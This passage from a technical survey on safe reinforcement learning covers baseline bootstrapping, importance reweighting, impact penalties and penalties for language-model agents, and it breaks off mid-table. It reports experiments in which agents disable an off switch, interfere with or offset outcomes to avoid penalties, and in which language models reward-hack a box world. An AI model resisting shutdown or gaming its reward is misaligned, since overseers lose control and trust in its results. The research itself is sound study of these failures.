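Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, criticise the assumption behind this algorithm. If the trusted policy sometimes takes every available action, assuming no error in its actions means accepting the whole estimated model. Their own method, baseline bootstrapping, sets a minimum count $n_{\min}$ and copies the trusted policy wherever the records fall short of it. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the records show action $a$ in state $s$. The new policy is

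$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_B(a \mid s) & \text{if } N(s,a) < n_{\min} \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{a':\,N(s,a') \ge n_{\min}} \pi_B(a' \mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ is the best well-documented action} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Poorly documented actions keep the probability they had. The algorithm gives the combined probability of the well-documented actions to the one with the highest estimated value. It then recalculates the estimated values under the new policy and applies the rule again, until the policy stops changing.

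Suppose the robot's trusted policy now follows the cautious program in 19 episodes out of 20 and takes the short route in the other. Its return is $0.95 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 8 = 4.2$. The minimum count is 7, the value that worked best for this method on one of the benchmarks in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022).

| Recorded episodes | Uses of the short route | New probability of the short route | New return |
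|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 5 | 1/20 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | about 50 | 1 | 8 |

After 100 episodes, the algorithm keeps the probability of taking the short route at 1/20, even if all five deliveries by that route went perfectly. After 1,000, the short route is well documented and has the highest estimated value, so the robot always takes it. The method can improve only on a policy that sometimes varies its actions. If the trusted policy never took the short route, the count would stay at zero and the algorithm would never adopt that route, however many episodes the owners recorded.

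Copying limits the harm from bad estimates. The records may be badly wrong about an action that appears in them only twice, but the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the old one did in the same state, so it cannot bet on the error. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return falls short of the trusted policy's by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{\min}}\log\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\text{gain in the estimated model}\big)$$

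where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. With practical values of $n_{\min}$, this guarantee is almost empty. Scholl and colleagues work it out for a simulated boat that tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. The model has only 25 states and 5 actions, and the trusted policy's return is about 30. To limit the possible loss to 8, they calculate a minimum count of 1,832,114 for each action in each state. (Their formula actually gives nearly 2.1 million for the $\delta = 0.05$ they name.) The case for a minimum count of 7 therefore rests on experiments.

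Laroche and colleagues tested baseline bootstrapping on many thousands of randomly generated sets of records, and reported both the overall average and the average over the worst 1% of runs. In a 5-by-5 grid where a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, optimising the estimated model beat the trusted policy on average. But it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large sets of records, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the records. Robust planning did even worse, because it kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the records were most plentiful, instead of directing it to the goal. Baseline bootstrapping matched or beat the trusted policy even in the worst 1% of runs, apart from slight losses when the minimum count was low and the records covered only 10 episodes.

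How much the method helps depends on how good the trusted policy is. On random decision processes with 50 states, less cautious methods did best when the trusted policy was not much better than acting at random, even in the worst runs, because such a policy was easy to improve on. When the trusted policy was close to optimal, only baseline bootstrapping performed well in the worst runs.

A looser variant may lower the probability of a poorly documented action but not raise it. For example, if the five short trips had gone badly, this variant could drop the short route. It has no proven guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

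Simple counting doesn't work when states never repeat exactly, as with the position and speed of a helicopter. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted similar situations, giving closer matches more weight. They then trained a neural network under the same rule. Ordinary deep Q-learning, a standard method for training such networks, did worse than the trusted policy on average and got the lowest possible score in the worst 10% of runs. With a minimum count of 8 or more, baseline bootstrapping beat the trusted policy both on average and in the worst 10%.

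### Reweighting old episodes

An alternative is to estimate a new policy's return directly from old episodes, without modelling the transitions at all. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed this approach in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). It gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have made more likely. If episode $i$ had return $G_i$, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

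$$\hat\rho(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_B(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The owners adopt the new policy only if a statistical lower bound on its return is high enough, and otherwise keep the old one.

For the robot, the trusted policy takes the short route with probability 1/20, and the proposed policy always takes it. Each recorded short trip therefore gets a weight of 20, and every other episode gets a weight of 0. If 5 of 100 episodes were short trips, the estimate is $5 \times 20 \times 8 / 100 = 8$, which is the correct value. With 3 short trips it would be 4.8, and with 7 it would be 11.2. If the estimate is normally distributed, an estimate of 8 from 100 episodes has a 95% lower bound of about 2.3. This is below the trusted policy's 4.2, so the owners keep the trusted policy. With 1,000 episodes, the same estimate has a lower bound of about 6.2, so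 they can switch to the proposed policy.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) object that the assumption of normality is false when there are few episodes. Long episodes are a worse problem because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 successive actions, the weight is $2^{20}$, or about a million, and one episode can outweigh all the others. The data needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, while the loss bound for baseline bootstrapping grows only in proportion to it. Reweighting has the advantage that its guarantees also apply to problems with infinitely many states.

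Simão and colleagues also deal with trusted policies that nobody has written down, such as the habits of a hospital's doctors. They estimate the policy from how often each action appears in the records and prove that this adds at most a further

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|X||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

to the possible loss, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and the chance that the guarantee fails rises by $2\delta'$. For the robot's 11 states and 4 actions, with 1,000 episodes, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta' = 0.05$, the extra loss could be as much as $10.7\,R_{\max}$, about a quarter of the largest possible gap between two policies.

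### A flaw in a safety proof

A fixed minimum count makes baseline bootstrapping abrupt. Six short trips change nothing, and the seventh can raise the probability of the short route from 1/20 to 1. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead give the new policy a budget $\epsilon$ for departing from the trusted one in each state:

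$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_B(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

The error $e(s,a)$ shrinks as the count grows, so changes to actions that appear often in the data use less of the budget. With the error formula and settings that Scholl and colleagues used for the boat, 5 short trips in 100 episodes would let the robot raise the probability of the short route from 1/20 to about 2/3. However, those settings include $\delta = 1$, which makes a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ vacuous.

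The soft method did better than the original in experiments, and its designers believed they had proved it safe. Scholl and colleagues found that the proof depends on an assumption that is false in general. The assumption is that the expected error at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the current error, so an agent never moves from well-documented states to much less familiar ones.

Their counterexample has one state with a single action, which leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. If $n = 2$ and the records contain that action 100 times, they contain each final state about 50 times. Errors are proportional to one over the square root of the count, so the errors in the final states are about 1.41 times larger. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, the assumption requires this ratio to be below about 1.05. With two final states, the assumption fails whenever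 $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. On randomly generated decision processes, they found no case in which the assumption held for a discount factor above 0.6.

They repaired the method by adding a second condition. In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the trusted one, judging by the average return that followed each action in the records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is then at most $\epsilon\, G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of an episode's return. In tests, the repaired algorithm did almost as well as the original.

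To test whether the guarantee was useful in practice, they returned to the boat and chose settings that ensured a return of at least 21.5, compared with the trusted policy's 29.5. They compared the repaired algorithm with a version whose sharper error formula accounts for how much the recorded returns vary, and with DUIPI, an older method that penalises actions whose estimated values are uncertain. The table gives the average return in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

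| Recorded steps | Repaired soft method | With the sharper error formula | DUIPI | Lower bound for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With a few thousand steps of data, these methods barely depart from the trusted policy. Even with a million steps in a world of 25 states, their return is well below the best possible return of 43.1. DUIPI makes the best use of large data sets, but its bound is approximate because it assumes that the values are normally distributed and ignores correlations between errors. None of the bounds failed in any run, which Scholl and colleagues take as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

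### Getting more out of the same records

Much of this data is needed because every state is treated as a separate unknown, even when states have something in common, such as a worn wheel that may slip equally often on every square. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, let designers state which actions share the same unknown probabilities. The algorithm then pools the counts for those actions. If the records show 5 attempts on each of two equally slippery squares, both actions get a count of 10, which is above a minimum of 7, while 5 is not. The proof of safety still holds because the pooled attempts are repetitions of the same experiment.

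They also discard some actions before looking at any data. For each state, they calculate the return the agent can guarantee even if every chance event goes against it, and the return it could get if every one went its way. If an action's best case is worse than the return the agent can guarantee, no optimal policy will use it. For example, a detour of at least 12 steps could earn the delivery robot at most $10 - 12 = -2$, while the long route earns 6 for certain, so the algorithm can drop the detour. A more exact check, using software that solves logical and algebraic constraints, proved impractical. One program finished after six hours without ruling out a single action, and another was still running after twelve.

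Across five simulated tasks, with 1,024 runs per task, pooling and discarding each cut the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude, though not on every task. In a taxi simulation where both applied, using them together worked best. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) reports similar savings from a different kind of structure, in which each part of the state depends on only a few others.

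Pooling also spreads mistakes, because a wrong estimate affects every square that shares it. On three of the tasks, some runs performed worse than the trusted policy, and the losses were larger with pooling. In a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, raising the minimum count from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses and kept most of the reduction in the data needed. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss stayed within the limit their guarantee allows. However, that limit was generous, at about 41 points for 20 rounds with a minimum count of 200 and 19 points with a minimum of 1,000.

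### Small steps with a learned world model

Counting doesn't work when the state is a camera image. Agents that work from images often learn a world model and improve their policy partly by predicting what would happen if they acted differently, but the model is reliable only where the agent has been. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the current policy almost never enters one region, and the world model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there when the true rewards are negative. A planner that relies on the model sends the agent into that region.

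They therefore limit how far the policy may move in one update. For every action in every state, the new probability divided by the old one must lie between $2 - C$ and $C$, for some $C$ between 1 and $1/\gamma$. The true gain is then at least the gain predicted by the world model, minus an error term that grows with the average episode length and with the model's mistakes in predicting rewards and next states. Only mistakes along the current policy's paths count, so the agent does not need records of every action in every state.

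In this method the trusted policy is the agent's policy before the latest update, so it changes with every update. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $C = 1.05$, one update can raise the robot's probability of taking the short route from 0.05 to at most 0.0525, but about 90 updates can raise it to 0.95. The error term applies to each update separately, so small permitted losses could add up to a large one.

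Delgrange and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze with two similar corridors. At the end of either corridor, the agent can step right for a small reward. Stepping up earns a large reward in the upper corridor and a large penalty in the lower one. An agent that always steps right doesn't need to tell the two ends apart. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that also discourages large policy changes, gave both ends the same internal representation and earned a return of about 4.8. The new algorithm, which also trains the agent to predict rewards and next states, learned to distinguish the two ends and earned about 8.

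On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, it scored higher overall than PPO and than a version of PPO that added the same prediction tasks without limiting how they could shift the policy. The experiments used a penalty on large changes instead of the strict limit, which is hard to enforce in a neural network, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. A variant that improved its policy only on episodes generated by the world model learned sensible behaviour in several games, but had a lower median score than the other methods.

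## Impact penalties: measuring change against a comparison state

A guarantee about return protects the vase only if breaking it lowers the return. An impact penalty brings this about without naming the vase, by charging the agent for change in general. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the comparison state, which describes the world as it was or as it would have been without some or all of the agent's actions. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the actual state and the comparison state, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent loses for that distance. Unlike the rule about going back, the penalty discourages deviations without forbidding them.

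Designers choose the comparison state and the deviation measure separately, and a bad choice of either can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### What to compare with

The simplest comparison state is the starting state, $s'_t = s_0$. It works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant to show what can go wrong when something else changes it too. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty rises. The agent can avoid this increase by taking the dish off the belt. This behaviour, in which the agent avoids a penalty by preventing a change it did not cause, is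 called interference.

An alternative is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, written $s_t^{(0)}$. (The number in brackets is the time at which the agent stops acting.) The customer eats the sushi in that world as well, so the agent has no reason to stop the customer. But this comparison causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would now be broken, so the agent is penalized for the difference at every step after the rescue. It can end the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing the task's own good result to get back to the comparison state is called offsetting.

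*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The "stepwise inaction" state, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the one the agent would reach by acting as it really did until the last step and then doing nothing. The agent is now penalized only once for rescuing the vase, in the step that earns the reward. Leaving the vase in its new place adds no further penalty, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

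### How to measure the distance

Two of the three main deviation measures use reachability, which says how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and a policy that never reaches $y$ contributes 0. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$. Lower values of $\gamma_r$ make distant states count as less reachable.

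The first measure, **unreachability**, is the difficulty of getting to the comparison state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

For the delivery robot, with the starting state as the comparison and $\gamma_r = 1$, each step of the short route incurs a penalty of 1, because the vase is broken from the first step on. The long route incurs no penalty. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the long route's penalties add up to about $0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.1$, because each step takes the robot one step further from home. Discounting therefore adds a small penalty for changes the agent can reverse, and this penalty grows with the time needed to reverse them.

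A single irreversible change can raise unreachability to its maximum of 1. When the comparison state is the starting state, breaking ninety-nine more vases after the first does not increase the per-step penalty. With stepwise inaction, the penalty for knocking over a whole shelf of vases in one step is the same as for knocking over one. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity.

Their remedy is **relative reachability**, the average loss of reachability over all $n$ states $y$ in the model:

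$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big\{0,\ R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big\}$$

A state adds to the penalty only if it is harder to reach from the actual state than from the comparison state. In the delivery example with $\gamma_r = 1$, the robot can reach all 11 states while the vase is intact, but only the 6 states with a broken vase after it breaks. Breaking the vase therefore gives a penalty of $5/11$.

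How often the robot incurs this penalty depends on the comparison state. Under stepwise inaction, it incurs the penalty once, on the step that breaks the vase, because on the second step the vase would be broken even if the robot paused. The short route then earns $8 - 5\beta/11$, which is less than the long route's 6 if $\beta$ is above 4.4. If the comparison is with inaction throughout, the broken vase counts as a loss on both steps. The short route then earns $8 - 10\beta/11$, which is less than 6 if $\beta$ is above 2.2.

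| Weight $\beta$ | Short route, stepwise inaction | Short route, inaction throughout | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6 |

When the comparison state is inaction throughout, the weight needed to protect the vase also depends on how long the robot keeps working after the damage. If both routes were nine steps longer after the point where the vase breaks, the robot would incur the $5/11$ penalty eleven times, and any weight above 0.4 would protect the vase.

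The penalty can also handle the delivery chute, which the strict rule about going back made unusable. If the box disappears for good when the robot reaches the goal, the model has 20 states: 9 with the box still on the robot and 11 without it. Delivering by the long route makes 9 of the 20 unreachable. The short route makes 9 unreachable when the vase breaks and 5 more on delivery. Under stepwise inaction, the long route earns $6 - 0.45\beta$ and the short route $8 - 0.7\beta$, so the robot spares the vase if $\beta$ is above 8. The robot is now penalized for the delivery itself, and the weight has to be nearly twice as large as before.

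The relative reachability penalty does increase with the damage, but the increases soon become tiny. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases, which has four states. Breaking the first vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of ½. Breaking the second puts one more out of reach, raising the total to ¾. With many vases, the same calculation gives a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$ for breaking $k$ of them. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but somebody would then have to supply judgements about what matters.

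**Attainable utility** replaces the list of states with $m$ auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t)\big|$$

$V_i(s)$ is the highest discounted return that an agent starting in $s$ could get from the $i$-th of these functions. Suppose one function gives the delivery robot a reward of 1 per step while the vase is whole, another gives it 1 per step while it is at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. When the robot steps onto the vase's square, the value of the first function falls from 10 to 0. The value of the second rises from 8.1 to 9, because the goal is one step away instead of two. The penalty is the average size of the two changes, $(10 + 0.9)/2 = 5.45$.

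This measure penalizes gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. Designers can use either convention with either measure, and the choice affects whether an agent lets people turn it off.

The auxiliary functions don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve what its designers care about.

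### Effects that come later

Stepwise inaction can fail to penalize delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step, and the agent could still pick it up. When the vase breaks two steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had paused for that last step. The comparison state therefore also contains a broken vase, and the agent is never penalized for the damage.

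Inaction rollouts close this gap. A rollout is a simulation of what happens from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The penalty compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the comparison state. For a measure built from values, Krakovna and colleagues replace each value $V_x$ with a weighted average along the rollout:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

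The label $x$ stands for a state in relative reachability and for a reward function in attainable utility. Let $x$ be a state with a whole vase, which the agent can reach until the vase breaks. In the rollout with the vase on the belt, the reachability of $x$ is 1 now and after one step, and 0 from the second step on, so the average is $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1 - \gamma^2$. In the other rollout, the vase stays off the belt and the average is 1. The difference is $\gamma^2$, or 0.98 if $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent receives almost the full penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

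Turner and colleagues use a simpler method that compares the two rollouts at a single later moment, nine steps into the episode in their tests. This misses anything that happens after that moment. Both methods need a model that predicts what the world will do without the agent, and both groups gave their agents a perfect one.

### Results in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three comparison states and three measures on the sushi and vase worlds, and on a third world with a box. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

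In the box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. A hidden performance score also reflects whether the agent behaved safely.

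| Comparison state | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Box in the corner | Takes the sushi | Takes the sushi |
| Inaction throughout | Box in the corner; puts the vase back if discounted | Puts the vase back, except when undiscounted and counting only losses | Puts the vase back; does so less reliably when counting only losses |
| Stepwise inaction | Box in the corner | Passes all three | Passes all three |

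Plain unreachability failed the box test with every comparison state. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it is then on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact earlier arrangement. Unreachability therefore gives the maximum penalty for pushing the box in either direction, and the agent takes the shorter path. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

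Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state as the comparison, but only because the penalty had no influence on the agent's choices. The agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

Inaction throughout worked as the comparison state for one version of relative reachability, which used no discount and counted only losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version does not penalize the rescue, and the agent has no penalty to offset by putting the vase back. Designers who also want to discourage reversible disruption, such as leaving a chair in a doorway, need stepwise inaction.

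These results show which incentives each design creates, but they make penalties look easier to use than they are. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance, a score that already accounts for the side effect. A designer worried about damage that nobody has thought of has no such score for choosing the weight.

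In a related test, the agent is shut down before it can reach its goal unless it disables an off switch within the first two steps. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state or pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do. A measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for this. When impact was measured against inaction throughout, agents using the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents using the versions that also counted gains left it alone. However, counting gains also penalizes the agent for improving things.

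Krakovna and colleagues had no results for stepwise inaction on this test, because their way of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic world. Turner and colleagues did test it. Attainable utility with stepwise inaction and rollouts left the switch alone, but the version that penalizes only losses disabled it. A version without rollouts also disabled it, because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step while the agent is on, this version's penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown.

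The two papers report different results when the starting state is the comparison state. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting state. In those by Turner and colleagues, the agent with the attainable utility penalty disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. The choice of weights may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight weights, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default.

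Turner and colleagues also tested a crate that could get stuck in a corner, a person pacing across the agent's path, a vase on a belt and a pallet moving towards a person. Attainable utility with stepwise inaction, rollouts and a penalty for gains as well as losses passed all five tests. Relative reachability, with inaction throughout and a penalty for losses only, failed on the vase and the off switch. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with their method's design choices. In the crate world, five random reward functions were enough to avoid the side effect.

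### SafeLife

Relative reachability is impractical in large worlds because it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other. Attainable utility needs only one value function for each auxiliary reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses this advantage to apply attainable utility to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states.

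SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. It earns rewards for tasks such as making grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward. The agent can destroy a pattern directly or disturb it by coming close. The side effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

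The penalty used stepwise inaction and a single auxiliary reward. To create this reward, the agent was first made to move at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which served as the reward although nobody had given it a meaning. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation. Then it trained on the real task, with a penalty for changing that amount. The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

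The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Make grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Make grey cells, new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

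Turner and colleagues also tested a naive penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. When only the agent changed the world, this penalty protected the green patterns well, and on two of the tasks it protected them better than attainable utility did, though its task reward was lower. It had an advantage in protecting the patterns because, in a static world, it measures nearly the same thing as the hidden score. When new cells kept appearing, it penalized the agent for changes the agent had not made, and the agent wandered around and usually earned nothing.

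One reason for the higher reward may be that attainable utility puts a limit on the charge for reversible changes. Suppose that the agent can certainly get from one state to another in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$. For any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 per step, the values of the two states then differ by at most

$$\frac{1 - \gamma^{\max(k_1, k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, the upper limit on the penalty is 1 for a change that takes one step to reverse, about 8.7 for one that takes ten, and about 33 for an irreversible change. An agent can therefore move a crate out of its way and receive only a small penalty. But because these are only upper limits, destroying a green pattern may bring no penalty if the auxiliary reward doesn't depend on that pattern.

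It is hard to predict how well a random reward function will protect the patterns. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, the opposite of the result in the small grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, just over half of the side effects remained under the same settings, compared with 28% in the main test. The agents also worked mostly in the eight environments they had trained in. When every episode took place in a new environment, side effects generally increased, though they stayed below the unpenalized agent's.

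With a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Even with a well-chosen weight, the agent could do damage while it was still learning.

### When doing nothing means a crash

In all of these tests, the agent could safely pause. Krakovna and colleagues give the contrasting example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the penalty compares the result with a crash in which the coffee would have spilled anyway. The agent therefore isn't penalized for the spill or for any other damage that a crash would also have caused.

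Rollouts make no difference here, because the car also crashes in the rollout from the actual state. Penalizing gains in what the agent can do could make things worse, since a car that stays on the road can do much more than a wreck, and the agent may incur a penalty for keeping it there.

A better comparison would be a policy that follows the road. The coffee stays in the cup under that policy, so the spill counts as a difference. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is hard to define such a policy independently of the task. Following the road, for example, does not apply to a cleaning robot. For tasks where people already have a policy they trust, that policy could supply the comparison state, as Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016.

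The same difficulty affects rollouts. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps. In the rollout, it takes off but can't prepare for landing, so the penalty may count a fall that would never have happened. They suggest using the agent's current policy in the rollout instead of inaction.

### Undoing harm, and telling harm from change

Stepwise inaction removes every incentive to offset the effects of an action, even when offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because in the simulation it never closes the door. Closing the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty. If the measure also counts gains,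 the agent receives a second penalty for saving the vase.

Inaction throughout works for the door, because the vase survives in the comparison state and the agent does best by keeping it whole. But it also rewards putting the rescued vase back on the belt. That should not be undone, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to find the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent would have to leave those consequences alone but could undo everything else. This needs a task with a clear goal state, and they leave other tasks as an open problem.

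Measuring the size of a change also doesn't show whether the change is bad. In another of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because a high one shuts the plant down and a low one still favours the toxic reaction. Designers could use auxiliary rewards that distinguish poison from oxygen, but they would then face the listing problem again, because they would have to know which substances to include.

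In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually has large effects. If a robot crosses a street instead of standing still, the weather some weeks later may be different. A penalty that compares exact outcomes could therefore be large for every action, and an agent that predicts better will find more of these differences. Describing the world more coarsely helps only in part, because the weather is a large-scale feature too. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes, an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. Crossing the street changes which days will be rainy but hardly changes the chance of rain on any given day. In 2021 they knew of no working method based on this idea.

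This makes the penalty's weight hard to choose. A cautious designer might start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights can be very narrow, so an agent that did nothing before a reduction could cause damage after it.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work has not shown a general impact penalty protecting things the designer did not list in a setting more demanding than SafeLife. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 still penalize change against a comparison state, but those that apply this method to practical tasks mostly rely on a separate judgement of what counts as harm.

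*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is the closest to the original idea. It uses stepwise inaction and averages the losses across several value functions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an attainable-utility penalty in a theoretical design for agents that accept correction. The penalty applies to changes in what the agent can expect given its beliefs about the world, and takes priority over the task.

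Other versions replace the deviation measure with a harm estimate. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts $\beta$ times a harm rate from the outcome of each action. It measures harm against a reference action, which may come from an existing policy, so the comparison can be with a sensible alternative to doing nothing. For language-model agents, *LCO* (2026) subtracts a term for side effects from the reward at each step. But as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes, researchers have mostly studied such agents' side effects by testing finished models.

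The old problem still appears in those tests. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the box world, with no penalty and no description of the task. Every model's hidden safety score was 6 to 10 points below the reward it could observe, where the best possible score is about 45. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether an impact penalty would close the gap.

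Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do test a penalty on language models. A main model proposes actions and gives each a utility $U$. Other models, the overseers, score the same actions, and the agent picks the action with the highest

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a designated safe action. This is attainable utility with the auxiliary values replaced by the overseers' opinions, so nobody has to compute what an agent could achieve under other goals.

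The weight $\lambda_t$ adjusts itself as the agent works. After each action, the program observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of violations that the user will accept and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and each clean step lowers it by 0.005. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up no higher than $\alpha$, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the safe action never causes a loss and that the overseers always score the safe action differently from other actions. A large enough weight then makes the agent choose the safe action every time.

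They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one of the games:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
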